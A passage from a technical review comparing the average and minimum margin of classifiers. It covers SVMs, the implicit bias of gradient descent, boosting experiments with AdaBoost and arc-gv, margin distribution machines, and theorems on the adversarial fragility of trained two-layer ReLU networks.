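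The hinge loss has a similar safeguard, since a point gains nothing once its output margin passes 1. Pelckmans and colleagues show that removing this floor from a standard SVM leaves exactly the average-margin rule. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, call the result the "unhinged loss" and prove that minimising it is equivalent to training a strongly regularised SVM. Consider an SVM that minimises

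(λ/2)‖w‖² + the average of max(0, 1 − w·zᵢ).

If every point lies within R of the origin and λ is at least R², the penalty keeps w so short that no output margin exceeds 1. The hinge loss's floor at zero then has no effect, and the solution is z̄/λ, which points in the average-margin direction. As λ shrinks towards zero on separable data, the solution approaches the hard-margin SVM. An SVM can therefore favour either the average or the minimum margin, depending on λ, which practitioners usually tune for accuracy.

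The average-margin rule also has an advantage in accuracy when some labels are wrong. If noise flips each label independently with probability ρ below one half, the expected value of yx shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ but keeps its direction. With enough data, the noisy labels therefore lead to the same classifier as the clean ones. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a contrasting result by Long and Servedio for a broad family of convex losses, including the logistic loss. There are separable data on which any such loss, combined with a linear classifier and any amount of this noise, does no better than random guessing. These results favour the average margin on accuracy, whereas the claim links accuracy to the minimum margin. But a rule unaffected by noise can still be a bad one, as the noise-free 20-point example shows.

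### An example with four training points

Olfat and Aswani illustrate both objectives with a training set of two positive examples, at (1, 2) and (10, 0), and two negative ones, at (−1, −2) and (−10, 0).

The zᵢ add up to a multiple of (11, 2), which is therefore the average-margin direction. Their convex hull is the line segment from (1, 2) to (10, 0), and its nearest point to the origin is the end at (1, 2), so that is the SVM's direction. Now add a kind of positive example that the training set happens to lack, at (1, −2), with a negative counterpart at (−1, 2). The margins are:

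| Point | SVM, w ∝ (1, 2) | Average margin, w ∝ (11, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), in training | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| (10, 0), in training | 4.47 | 9.84 |
| Training average | 3.35 | 5.59 |
| (1, −2), unseen | −1.34 | 0.63 |

The SVM mislabels the unseen point and the average-margin classifier gets it right. In the population that Olfat and Aswani describe, half of all inputs are at the far points, a quarter are at the near points in the training set, and a quarter are at the unseen near points. The error rates under attack are then:

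| Radius of attack | SVM error | Average-margin error |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.63 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.63 to 1.34 | 25% | 25% |
| 1.34 to 2.24 | 25% | 50% |
| 2.24 to 4.47 | 50% | 50% |
| 4.47 to 9.84 | 100% | 50% |
| above 9.84 | 100% | 100% |

The average-margin classifier is more accurate without an attack and more robust to very small and very large attacks, but the SVM is more robust to attacks of size between 1.34 and 2.24. Raising the minimum margin from 1.34 to 2.24 lowers accuracy on new data from 100% to 75%, so the first part of the claim does not hold here. This doesn't contradict the bounds for linear classifiers, because with R = 10, γ² = 5 and n = 4, the ratio R²/(γ²n) is 5, which is too large to limit an error rate.

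The conflict comes from the small sample. A larger training set would contain k pairs of near points, each equally likely to be of either kind. The chance that all k pairs are of one kind is 1 in 2ᵏ⁻¹, or about 6% for five pairs and 0.2% for ten. Once both kinds appear, the SVM's direction is (1, 0), which labels the whole population correctly, with margins of 1 and 10. If both kinds appear equally often, (1, 0) is also the best direction for the average margin. Olfat and Aswani also make their proof easier by choosing μ after seeing the sample and setting it to zero whenever the near points are not all of the kind that misleads the SVM. The example proves that the objectives can conflict in a way that affects accuracy, but does not show how often this happens.

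### The path that gradient descent takes

Ordinary training does not mention either margin. It typically minimises a loss such as the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−w·zᵢ)), summed over the training points, and it lets w grow to any length. Gradient descent with step size η repeats the update

w ← w + η Σ zᵢ / (1 + exp(w·zᵢ)).

If training starts at w = 0, every exponential equals 1 and every point has weight 1/2, so the first step is in the direction of Σ zᵢ. After that step, the classifier has the largest average margin possible for a linear classifier without an intercept on this training set. Any later change of direction can only lower it.

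Later steps change the direction because the weights stop being equal. Once the output margins are large, a point's weight is close to exp(−w·zᵢ), so a point with an output margin of 10 has less than 1% of the weight of a point with an output margin of 5. As w grows, the points with the smallest margins dominate the sum, and w becomes a combination of support vectors, like the SVM's solution.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. For separable data, any starting point and a small enough step size, gradient descent on the logistic loss satisfies

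w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the hard-margin SVM solution, scaled so that ŵ·zᵢ = 1 at the support vectors, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. (In the exceptional cases, it grows no faster than log log t.) The direction of w therefore converges to that of the SVM. The logarithm appears because progress slows itself down. When w is about g times ŵ, each support vector has weight of about exp(−g), so g increases by an amount proportional to exp(−g) at each step. A quantity that grows in this way increases like log t.

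The main term grows like log t while ρ(t) stays about the same size, so the effect of ρ(t) on the direction fades only like 1/log t. The gap between the current minimum margin and the SVM's shrinks at the same rate, while the loss falls much faster, like 1/t. If the gap followed 1/log t exactly, it would fall to half its step-1,000 value only by step 1,000,000.

In the four-point example, gradient descent with very small steps turns w steadily from (11, 2) towards (1, 2). The minimum margin rises from 1.34 towards 2.24, and the average falls from 5.59 towards 3.35. The classifier labels every training point correctly from the first step onwards. But once the minimum margin passes 1.79, it mislabels the unseen near points, and its population error jumps from 0% to 25%. In Wu and Yu's logistic regression on handwritten zeros and ones, the minimum margin also rises while the average falls.

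For linear classifiers, this largely proves the third part of the claim. When training starts from zero on separable data, the minimum margin in the limit is at least as large as after the first step, and the average margin is no larger. The result depends on the starting point, because from a random direction the average margin may begin close to zero and training may at first raise it. The result also compares only the first step with the limit, which training may take a long time to approach.

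How far real training gets along this path therefore matters. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, studied the early phase, in which w turns partly towards the SVM's direction much sooner than the 1/log t rate suggests. If the inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin and some linear classifier separates them with margin γ, Bao's guarantee typically covers this turn only up to a cosine of about √γ between w and the SVM's direction, which is 0.1 when γ = 0.01. Good accuracy may not require full convergence, though. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, reports a proof by Shamir that, much earlier in training, enough of the points already have a large enough margin to guarantee good accuracy on new data. That guarantee depends on the lower part of the margin distribution rather than on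 its minimum.

The training algorithm also affects how fast the margin gap shrinks and which margin is maximised. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), dividing each step by the length of the gradient shrinks the gap at a rate of 1/t, and accelerated methods reach log t/t². Adam, which rescales each coordinate of the step separately, converges to the SVM's direction if a small stabilising constant in its formula stays fixed. Without that constant, Adam maximises the smallest value of w·zᵢ divided by the largest entry of w. The resulting classifier is the most robust to attacks whose size is measured by the sum of the changes to all coordinates.

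The usual way to include an intercept is to give every input an extra coordinate equal to 1. Soudry and colleagues point out that gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b² under the margin constraints, whereas the standard SVM minimises ‖w‖² alone. The classifier that gradient descent converges to can therefore have a smaller minimum margin in the original input space than the SVM does.

### When the objectives agree

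The objectives sometimes select the same classifier. Suppose that the average-margin solution, u, gives every training point the same margin m. For any other unit vector w,

minimum margin of w ≤ average margin of w ≤ average margin of u = m = minimum margin of u.

So u also maximises the minimum margin, and there is no trade-off.

Orthogonal points of equal length meet this condition. If n such points have length r, their sum has length r√n, and each point's margin is r²/(r√n) = r/√n. The two objectives can also agree when the margins are unequal. If the zᵢ are (1, 1), (1, −1), (5, 1) and (5, −1), both objectives choose the direction (1, 0), although the margins are 1 and 5. The objectives agree exactly when the mean of the zᵢ lies in the same direction from the origin as the nearest point of their convex hull. Symmetric data of the kind Wu and Yu mention have this property.

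Random points in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal and have nearly equal lengths, so one might expect the conflict to fade there. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) studies when every training point becomes a support vector and so has the same margin under the SVM. For n training points whose coordinates are independent Gaussians of equal variance, this happens with high probability when the dimension is well above n log n. Later work by Ardeshir and colleagues, which Hsu and colleagues describe, places the transition at about 2n log n. When there are instead ten times as many points as dimensions, a formula by Buhot and Gordon implies that only about 10% of the points are support vectors.

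Even when every point is a support vector, the two objectives can select different classifiers, because the SVM equalises the margins and the average-margin solution may not. In the 20-point example above, every point is a support vector, yet the two classifiers are almost perpendicular. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, y the vector of labels, and K = XXᵀ the matrix of dot products between inputs. When all points are support vectors, the SVM solution is proportional to XᵀK⁻¹y, while the average-margin solution is proportional to Xᵀy. These have the same direction if K is a multiple of the identity matrix, as it is when the inputs are orthogonal and of equal length.

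For Gaussian inputs with labels unrelated to them, a short calculation shows that the cosine of the angle between the two solutions is about √(1 − n/d). With 1,000 points, the transition is at a d of about 13,800, where the cosine is 0.96, so the SVM achieves 96% of the largest possible average margin. This share approaches 100% as d grows. Real data usually have strongly correlated coordinates, so the number of pixels in an image may greatly overstate its effective dimension. Hsu and colleagues replace d with measures of effective dimension that account for differences in variance.

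High dimensions also weaken the link between the minimum margin and accuracy. For the orthogonal points, R²/(γ²n) equals exactly 1, so the bound gives no guarantee. Hsu and colleagues show that the usual margin bound is at least 1/2 in their setting once every point is a support vector. Bounds based on the margin distribution don't help, because all the margins are equal. Yet Muthukumar and colleagues had proved that the test error can still approach zero in some of these cases. This low error must therefore be due to the structure of the data rather than the size of the margin.

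### The minimum margin as a measure of robustness

If robustness means the size of the smallest perturbation that causes a training point to be misclassified, the hard-margin SVM is the most robust linear classifier. An attacker who can move every point by up to ε lowers every margin by exactly ε, so the classifier with the largest minimum margin stays the same. In the separable case, adversarial training of a hard-margin SVM therefore gives the same direction as ordinary training. Olfat and Aswani find this in their example, where adversarially trained SVMs do no better than the ordinary one for any training radius below 2.24.

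Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, extended the connection to data that no linear classifier can separate. They imagine an adversary who may shift each training point xᵢ by some δᵢ, with a total budget of Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c. Choosing w and b to minimise the worst total hinge loss that this adversary can cause turns out to be the same as minimising

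c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

This is a regularised SVM, and nothing in the formula refers to an adversary.

The proof uses the fact that shifting a point by a distance s raises its hinge loss by at most s‖w‖. An adversary with a total budget of c can therefore raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖, however it divides the budget. When the data are not separable, every classifier mislabels at least one point. That point already has a positive loss, so the adversary can use the entire budget on it and raise the total by the full c‖w‖. On separable data, the adversary may have to use part of the budget to move a point to where its loss becomes positive, and the regularised loss is then only an upper bound on the total loss the adversary can cause.

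In robustness benchmarks, unlike in this theorem, the adversary can move every input independently by up to ε. The penalty then goes inside each hinge-loss term, which becomes max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖), and points far enough on the correct side still add nothing to the loss. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a regularised SVM has the highest possible robust accuracy at a given radius.

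Xu and colleagues also used the equivalence to prove that regularised SVMs become accurate on new data as the training set grows. They pair test points with training points of the same class that lie within distance c. With enough data, nearly every test point can be paired, so the test set is approximately a perturbed copy of the training set, and a classifier protected against perturbations does nearly as well on it. Like the covering argument by Sokolić and colleagues, this proof can require a very large sample in high dimensions. But it derives both accuracy and robustness from the same penalty on ‖w‖, and for a hard-margin SVM, ‖w‖ is the reciprocal of the minimum margin.

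## Experiments with boosting and support vector machines

The results so far come from proofs and small constructed examples. Experiments can test the claim more directly by training classifiers to have a larger minimum or average margin and measuring their error on new data. Researchers first did this in the late 1990s with boosting, and later with variants of the SVM.

### The margin of a vote

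Boosting combines many simple rules, called base classifiers, each of which need only be slightly better than guessing. They are often decision trees, which ask a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the input. The best-known boosting algorithm, AdaBoost, starts with equal weights on all training examples. In round t it trains a base classifier hₜ on the weighted examples, gives it a voting weight αₜ, and multiplies the weight of example i by exp(−αₜyᵢhₜ(xᵢ)), so that mislabelled examples count for more in the next round. The final classifier predicts the sign of Σ αₜhₜ(x). In this notation, the vote margin defined earlier is

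yᵢ Σ αₜhₜ(xᵢ) / Σ αₜ,

which runs from −1, when every voter is wrong, to +1, when every voter is right.

The vote margin in boosting is an output margin, normalised by the total voting weight, and it can differ greatly from the distance to the decision boundary. For example, suppose the classifier is a single stump, a decision tree with one split, that tests whether some coordinate exceeds 0.5. A correctly classified point at 0.501 has the largest possible vote margin, 1, but an attacker can change its classification by moving it only 0.001. The boosting experiments therefore provide evidence about the link between margins and accuracy, but not about resistance to attack.

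AdaBoost's test error often kept falling long after its training error had reached zero. This was surprising because each round makes the combined classifier larger, which could cause it to overfit. Schapire and colleagues proposed in 1998 that the extra rounds helped by raising the margins.

### Arc-gv

Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, put this explanation to the test with an algorithm that maximises the minimum margin. The algorithm, arc-gv, differs from AdaBoost only in its voting weights. Let rₜ be the edge of hₜ, meaning the weighted share of training examples it labels correctly minus the share it mislabels, and let m be the minimum margin of the vote so far. AdaBoost uses the first term below, and arc-gv subtracts the second:

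αₜ = ½ ln((1 + rₜ)/(1 − rₜ)) − ½ ln((1 + m)/(1 − m)).

Arc-gv gives a base classifier a positive vote only if its edge exceeds the current minimum margin, m. Such a classifier always exists while m is below m*, the largest achievable minimum margin. A weighted vote that achieves m* has a margin of at least m* on every example, so any weighted average of its margins over the examples is at least m*. That average is also a weighted average of the edges of the base classifiers in the vote, so at least one of them has an edge of m* or more.

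Breiman used trees with 16 leaves (end points) and found that arc-gv had higher margins than AdaBoost but did worse on test data in almost every case. Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment on five data sets, two of which consist of handwritten digits. These are their averages over ten random splits, after 500 rounds:

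| Data set | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Minimum margin, AdaBoost | Minimum margin, arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 3.04% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46% | 7.69% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96% | 1.76% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04% | 2.38% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
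| Splice | 3.18% | 3.45% | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

Arc-gv had a larger minimum margin and a higher test error than AdaBoost on all five data sets. The largest difference in test error, on ionosphere, is the least reliable, because each test set had only 36 examples and the difference amounts to about one and a half of them. The digit test sets were much larger, with 5,000 images each. A larger minimum margin is therefore not sufficient for lower test error. Arc-gv's margins were also higher overall, so even a higher margin distribution was not sufficient in these runs.

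Reyzin and Schapire attributed Breiman's result to the complexity of arc-gv's trees. Breiman had fixed the number of leaves, but arc-gv produced deeper trees than AdaBoost, and there are many more ways to arrange 16 leaves in a deep tree than in a shallow one. The bound of Schapire and colleagues rises with the complexity of the base classifiers, so a higher margin does not guarantee a lower bound. Arc-gv's individual trees also had a larger gap between training and test error than AdaBoost's on every data set.

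This explanation fits some datasets better than others. For the digits 1 and 7, the average depths were almost equal and the individual trees' gaps were 2.0 and 1.9 percentage points, yet arc-gv's test error was nearly twice AdaBoost's.

### The same comparison with stumps

To hold complexity fixed, Reyzin and Schapire ran both algorithms again with stumps, for 100 rounds on each of 100 splits:

| Data set | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Minimum margin, AdaBoost | Minimum margin, arc-gv | Average margin, AdaBoost | Average margin, arc-gv |
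|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.29% | 4.15% | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Ionosphere | 9.58% | 10.27% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.10% | 1.12% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 6.28% | 6.38% | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Splice | 6.79% | 7.22% | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

AdaBoost's average margin was at least twice arc-gv's on all five data sets, and its test error was lower on four of them. Reyzin and Schapire concluded that arc-gv had worsened the rest of the margin distribution to increase the minimum margin, and suggested designing algorithms to maximise the average or median margin instead.

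The table is weaker evidence for the average margin than that suggests. The classifier with the larger average margin was more accurate on four of the five data sets, and the classifier with the larger minimum margin was more accurate on three. Five data sets are too few to show which margin predicts accuracy better. The differences in error are also small. On the digits 1 and 7, AdaBoost's average margin was two and a half times arc-gv's, but its test error was only 0.02 percentage points lower. Reyzin and Schapire add that with more rounds the two algorithms' margin distributions start to converge, as do their test errors.

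Other comparisons gave mixed results. *Analysis of boosting algorithms using the smooth margin function* (2008) describes Grove and Schuurmans's 1998 experiments with LP-AdaBoost, another algorithm designed to maximise the minimum margin. AdaBoost had smaller minimum margins than LP-AdaBoost, but larger margins overall and often better test performance. In the 2008 paper's own experiments, however, test error fell "dramatically" as a preset margin was raised. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011) also compared AdaBoost with LP-AdaBoost, using the margin at the threshold where their margin-distribution bound is tightest. AdaBoost usually had a larger margin by this measure and a smaller test error.

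Breiman's case also rested on his sharper bound for the minimum margin. In *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (2010, final version 2013), Gao and Zhou removed that advantage by proving a bound based on the margin distribution that is sharper than Breiman's. They also showed that the minimum margin is not special, since the second or third smallest margin gives a bound of the same order in the number of examples.

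All of this concerns AdaBoost and its close relatives. *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (2020) treats the stump results as evidence for the margin explanation, but argues that margins do not fully explain gradient boosting, a related family of methods.

### From the minimum to the mean and variance

Gao and Zhou also proved a bound that contains the average margin and the variance of the margins. An elementary inequality shows why the two work better together. If the average margin is a and the variance is v, the share of points with a margin of t or less, for any t below a, is at most

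v / (v + (a − t)²).

Classifier B in the five-point example has an average margin of 1 and a variance of 3.24. By the inequality, at most 80% of its points can have margins of 0.1 or less, and exactly 80% do. Classifier A has the same average but zero variance, so every point has a margin of 1.

Zhang and Zhou (2013), in *Large Margin Distribution Machine*, built this idea into the SVM. Writing the output margin as yᵢ(w·xᵢ), their method minimises

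½‖w‖² + λ₁ · (variance of the margins) − λ₂ · (mean of the margins) + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ)).

When λ₁ and λ₂ are zero, this is an ordinary SVM. The variance term counteracts the distortion from distant points. In the 20-point example of the previous section, the average-margin direction, (100, −1), mislabels 18 points. With only the first three terms, raising λ₁ turns the solution towards the SVM's direction, (0.11, 1), and a very small λ₁ is enough to label all 20 points correctly.

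Zhang and Zhou compared the method with ordinary SVMs on 20 small data sets of 106 to 1,000 examples and 12 larger ones with up to 8.4 million. They trained on a random half of each data set and tested on the other half, repeating this 30 times for the small data sets and 10 times for the large ones. On the small data sets they also tried a kernel, which maps the inputs into a richer space so that the boundary can curve. The last column gives results for the pure average-margin rule of Pelckmans and colleagues.

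| Comparison | SVM accuracy | Margin distribution machine | Significantly better / no difference / worse than SVM | Average margin only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 small sets, linear | 81.3% | 82.3% | 12 / 8 / 0 | 65.0% |
| 20 small sets, kernel | 84.4% | 85.4% | 10 / 10 / 0 | 70.1% |
| 12 large sets, linear | 91.3% | 91.9% | 6 / 6 / 0 | 78.6% |

The new method won or tied every time, but its advantage averaged about one percentage point and never exceeded four. It usually had a slightly smaller minimum margin than the SVM but larger margins on most other examples. Zhang and Zhou concluded that the margin distribution matters more than the minimum margin for this kind of classifier.

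The tuning favours the new method. Zhang and Zhou chose the SVM's only regularisation setting, C, from 10, 50 and 100, while their own method had the same choices for C and a further grid for λ₁ and λ₂. All three values of C give weak regularisation. An SVM moves towards the average-margin solution when regularisation is strong, so these values kept it from trading minimum margin for average margin. At least one of the new method's wins may also have little to do with margins. On the planning-relax data set, its linear version scored 70.6% with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and the average-margin rule had exactly the same figures with and without a kernel. All three classifiers probably gave every test point the same label.

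The average-margin rule did far worse here than in the tests by Pelckmans and colleagues, where it nearly matched its competitors. Zhang and Zhou point out that it gives a trivial solution when the classes differ in size, because of the intercept problem described earlier. On five of the 20 small data sets, its accuracy was identical with and without a kernel, as expected of a classifier that assigns every input to the same class.

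In *Margin Distribution and Learning*, Garg and Roth (2003) derived a complexity measure from the observed margins and an algorithm that minimises it, which they reported "consistently outperforms SVM". In the same table of Zhang and Zhou's results, this algorithm averaged 74.3% accuracy on the small data sets, seven points below the SVM. On one of them its accuracy was 50.1% with a standard deviation of 50.3 points, so it must have been close to 0% in about half the runs and close to 100% in the rest. Because the objective is non-convex, the algorithm can get stuck at a poor solution, and the low average may be due more to failed optimisation than to a bad objective.

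In *Optimal Margin Distribution Machine*, Zhang and Zhou (2016) simplified their earlier method and renamed it, because a better margin distribution is not necessarily a "larger" one. The new version aims for an output margin of 1 at every point by minimising ½‖w‖² plus a penalty on the squared deviation of each margin from 1. The penalty ignores deviations smaller than a tolerance D and weights shortfalls and excesses separately. A point can therefore be penalised for lying too far on the correct side, whereas an average-margin term would reward it. The method still favours larger distances, because a point with an output margin of 1 lies 1/‖w‖ from the boundary and the first term keeps ‖w‖ small. Zhang and Zhou again report better accuracy than the SVM, on 32 regular and 10 large data sets. *On the Optimization of Margin Distribution* (2022) continues this work using the average margin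 and the semi-variance, which counts deviations on only one side of the mean.

### An experiment that measured robustness

Zhang and Zhou compared accuracy, not resistance to attack. Olfat and Aswani measured both, using the SVM with an average-margin term described in the previous section. They trained linear classifiers to separate handwritten zeros from ones with 10% of the MNIST training data, repeated this 50 times, and attacked the test images. The accuracies were:

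| Training method | Attack of size 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM, penalty on ‖w‖² | 94.0% | 93.8% | 92.1% |
| SVM with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights | 99.7% | 99.5% | 71.4% |
| Method of Song and colleagues, which discounts outliers | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| Adversarially trained SVM | 99.6% | 99.5% | 97.9% |
| SVM with an average-margin term | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.3% |

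The average-margin term gave the best result in every column, so the gain in robustness did not reduce accuracy here. Its advantage over adversarial training was only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

The much larger advantage over the ordinary SVM is harder to interpret. The adversarially trained classifier still labels 97.9% of the test images correctly under attacks of size 1.0, so a wide gap separates nearly all the zeros from the ones. On separable data, an ordinary SVM with a weak enough penalty points in almost the same direction as an adversarially trained one, and should have had similar accuracy. The ordinary SVM's 94.0% accuracy may therefore be due to the choice of penalty rather than to any harm from a large minimum margin.

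Olfat and Aswani also generated artificial data in 200 dimensions, with each class scattered around its own lower-dimensional surface. The average-margin term improved accuracy and robustness when there were few training examples and the surfaces had few dimensions. They expect the method to work best on small samples, and suspect it may do poorly on large ones unless the weight on the average-margin term shrinks as the sample grows. They left its effect on deep networks to future work.

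## Theorems about the margins of trained neural networks

Soudry and colleagues' theorem, on which Wu and Yu relied, covers only linear classifiers. A similar theorem holds for many neural networks, but it concerns the output margin normalised by the size of the weights. A network can have a large normalised margin even when the training points are very close to the decision boundary. In several settings that researchers have analysed, ordinary training leaves every training point close to the boundary, so the minimum and average input margins are both far below what a network of the same kind could reach.

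### A margin in the space of weights

The simplest networks that the theorem covers have two layers. The first layer consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called its bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This rule, max(0, z), is the ReLU activation function. The second layer adds up the neurons' outputs with weights of its own:

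f(x) = Σ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

The network predicts class +1 or −1 according to the sign of f(x), and its width is the number of neurons.

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights and biases by any positive number α multiplies its output by αᴸ, for some fixed L. For f, L is 2, so doubling every weight and bias quadruples f(x). Deeper ReLU networks are homogeneous if they have no biases, and L is then the number of layers.

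Lyu and Li proved the main theorem in 2019, and Ji and Telgarsky strengthened it in 2020. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, restate it for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Suppose that the logistic or exponential loss of a homogeneous ReLU network falls low enough at some moment that the network labels every training point correctly. From then on the loss tends to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to that of a KKT point of

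minimise ‖θ‖ subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point i,

where θ stands for all the weights and biases together. A KKT point is a solution that meets the first-order conditions for an optimum.

This is the SVM's problem with ‖θ‖ in place of ‖w‖. Because the network is homogeneous, solving it is equivalent to maximising the smallest value of yᵢf(xᵢ)/‖θ‖ᴸ, the minimum normalised output margin. For a linear classifier, that ratio is also the distance from xᵢ to the boundary. In a network, the distance depends on how quickly f changes around xᵢ, which can differ greatly between two networks with the same ‖θ‖.

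The theorem also does not show that gradient descent maximises the margin. The network's optimisation problem, unlike the SVM's, is not convex, so a KKT point need not even be a local optimum.

For two-layer networks, the first-order conditions say that

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ,

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active on example i and 0 if it is not, with values in between allowed exactly at the threshold. The λᵢ are never negative, and λᵢ is zero unless yᵢf(xᵢ) equals exactly 1. Every neuron's weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of training examples, much like the SVM's. Neurons with a positive vⱼ point towards positive examples and away from negative ones, and neurons with a negative vⱼ do the opposite.

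### Three networks that fit the same points

An example from Vardi and colleagues shows how short weights and small distances can occur together. It has 10,000 training points in d = 10,000 dimensions. Point i has the value 100 in coordinate i and zero everywhere else, so the points are orthogonal and have length √d = 100. The first 5,000 points have the label +1 and the others −1.

A network can fit them by giving every example its own neuron, with wᵢ = 2xᵢ/d, bᵢ = −1 and vᵢ = yᵢ. Each neuron computes 2 − 1 = 1 on its own example and −1 on every other example, where it stays inactive. To change a prediction, an attacker has to switch off the example's own neuron or switch on another one. Either takes a perturbation of at least 50, because ‖wᵢ‖ is 0.02.

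Halving the weight vectors and setting the biases to zero leaves the outputs at the training points at +1 and −1. But each neuron is now exactly at its threshold on every example except its own, so a small step from a positive example towards all the negative ones switches on 5,000 negative neurons. A step of length 2.83 changes the output from 1 to −1, and the decision boundary is 1.41 from the example.

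A third network, not in the paper, replaces the neurons of each class with a single neuron whose weight vector is the sum of their weight vectors. It also outputs +1 and −1 at the training points, and its boundary is at distance 1 from each of them.

The table compares the three networks and gives the input margin that ‖θ‖ guarantees for each. Multiplying vⱼ by a positive number and dividing wⱼ and bⱼ by it leaves f unchanged, so each row uses the version with the smallest ‖θ‖. The sum of |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ is a Lipschitz constant for the network and never exceeds ‖θ‖²/2, so an output margin of 1 implies an input margin of at least 2/‖θ‖².

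| Network | ‖θ‖² | Guaranteed input margin | Actual input margin at the training points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, with biases | 20,004 | 0.0001 | at least 50 |
| One neuron per example, no biases | 200 | 0.01 | 1.41 |
| One neuron per class | 2.83 | 0.71 | 1 |

The least robust network has the shortest parameter vector θ. The biases make the first network robust, but there are 10,000 of them, which makes θ long. Merging neurons shortens θ because 5,000 orthogonal vectors of length 0.01 add up to a vector of length only 0.71. Shortening θ raises the guaranteed margin, but the actual margin falls. This is possible because the actual margins of the first two networks are far above their guaranteed margins.

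In the second and third networks, every training point has the same input margin, so the minimum and average margins are equal. Both margins are lower than in the first network.

### One perturbation for every training point

The example compares networks that someone wrote down by hand. Vardi and colleagues proved that training leads to fragile networks too. Let m training points have length √d, let q be the largest absolute dot product between any two of them, and suppose that neither class is rare. If

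m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(q + 1)),

then for every two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point, whatever its width, there is a single vector

z = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, of length at most a constant times √(d/m),

that changes the prediction at every training point. Subtracting z from a positive example takes the output from 1 to −1 or lower, and adding it to a negative example does the reverse. The direction of z is the one that maximises the average margin of a linear classifier. Meanwhile, a network with one neuron per example withstands perturbations of order √d at all of these points.

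With d = 10,000 and exactly orthogonal points, the condition allows up to 3,333 points. If the classes are equally large, the constants in the proof then limit the length of z to about 9, compared with 50 for the robust network. Points in random directions commonly have dot products of 200 or more, so the condition allows only about a dozen of them.

The proof first shows that every training point has an output margin of exactly 1. Suppose some point had a larger output margin. The KKT conditions would then force its multiplier λ to be zero, so its output would have to come from the other examples. Their dot products with it are small, so one of them would need a very large λ. But this would raise that example's own output margin above 1, where the KKT conditions force its λ to be zero, which is a contradiction.

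The next step is to move a positive example along −Σ yᵢxᵢ. Each positive neuron's weight vector is a sum of the yᵢxᵢ with non-negative coefficients, and because the examples are nearly orthogonal, its dot product with Σ yᵢxᵢ cannot be negative. The move therefore never raises the input to a positive neuron, and by the same reasoning it never lowers the input to a negative one. Some negative neurons may start out inactive, and raising their input has no effect until it reaches zero. The KKT conditions limit how far below zero these inputs can be, so a short first stretch brings them all up to zero. A second stretch then lowers the network's output by at least 2.

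Because z depends only on the training data, the same perturbation works on every two-layer network that gradient flow could reach. This fits researchers' observations that one perturbation can change a network's predictions for many images and that attacks on one network often work on another.

The theorem contradicts Wu and Yu's account, at least for these data. All the output margins are equal, so their minimum equals their average. All the input margins are at most ‖z‖, so their minimum and average are both low, while another network has larger values of both. Training has therefore not increased the minimum input margin by reducing the average.

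The result covers only training points, not new inputs, and only two-layer networks trained on fewer points than there are dimensions. Vardi and colleagues relax the limit on the number of points by applying it only to those with an output margin of exactly 1, but the number of such points is hard to know in advance. They also trained networks on random points in up to 1,000 dimensions, with as many as d^1.5 points (about 31,600 when d = 1,000). At least 92% of the points had an output margin within 10% of the smallest. A single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the predictions at all of these points, and varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made little difference.

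Unlike in normal practice, training in these experiments continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, and the step size grew by 10% every 100 steps. The labels were also random, so the networks could not learn anything that would generalise to new data.

### Accurate but fragile on new data

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs. The data form k clusters, each scattered around a centre of length √d with standard deviation σ in every direction. The centres are nearly orthogonal, and all the inputs in a cluster have the same label. The training set has at least k ln²d examples, which is enough to include every cluster, and the number of examples may be much larger than the dimension.

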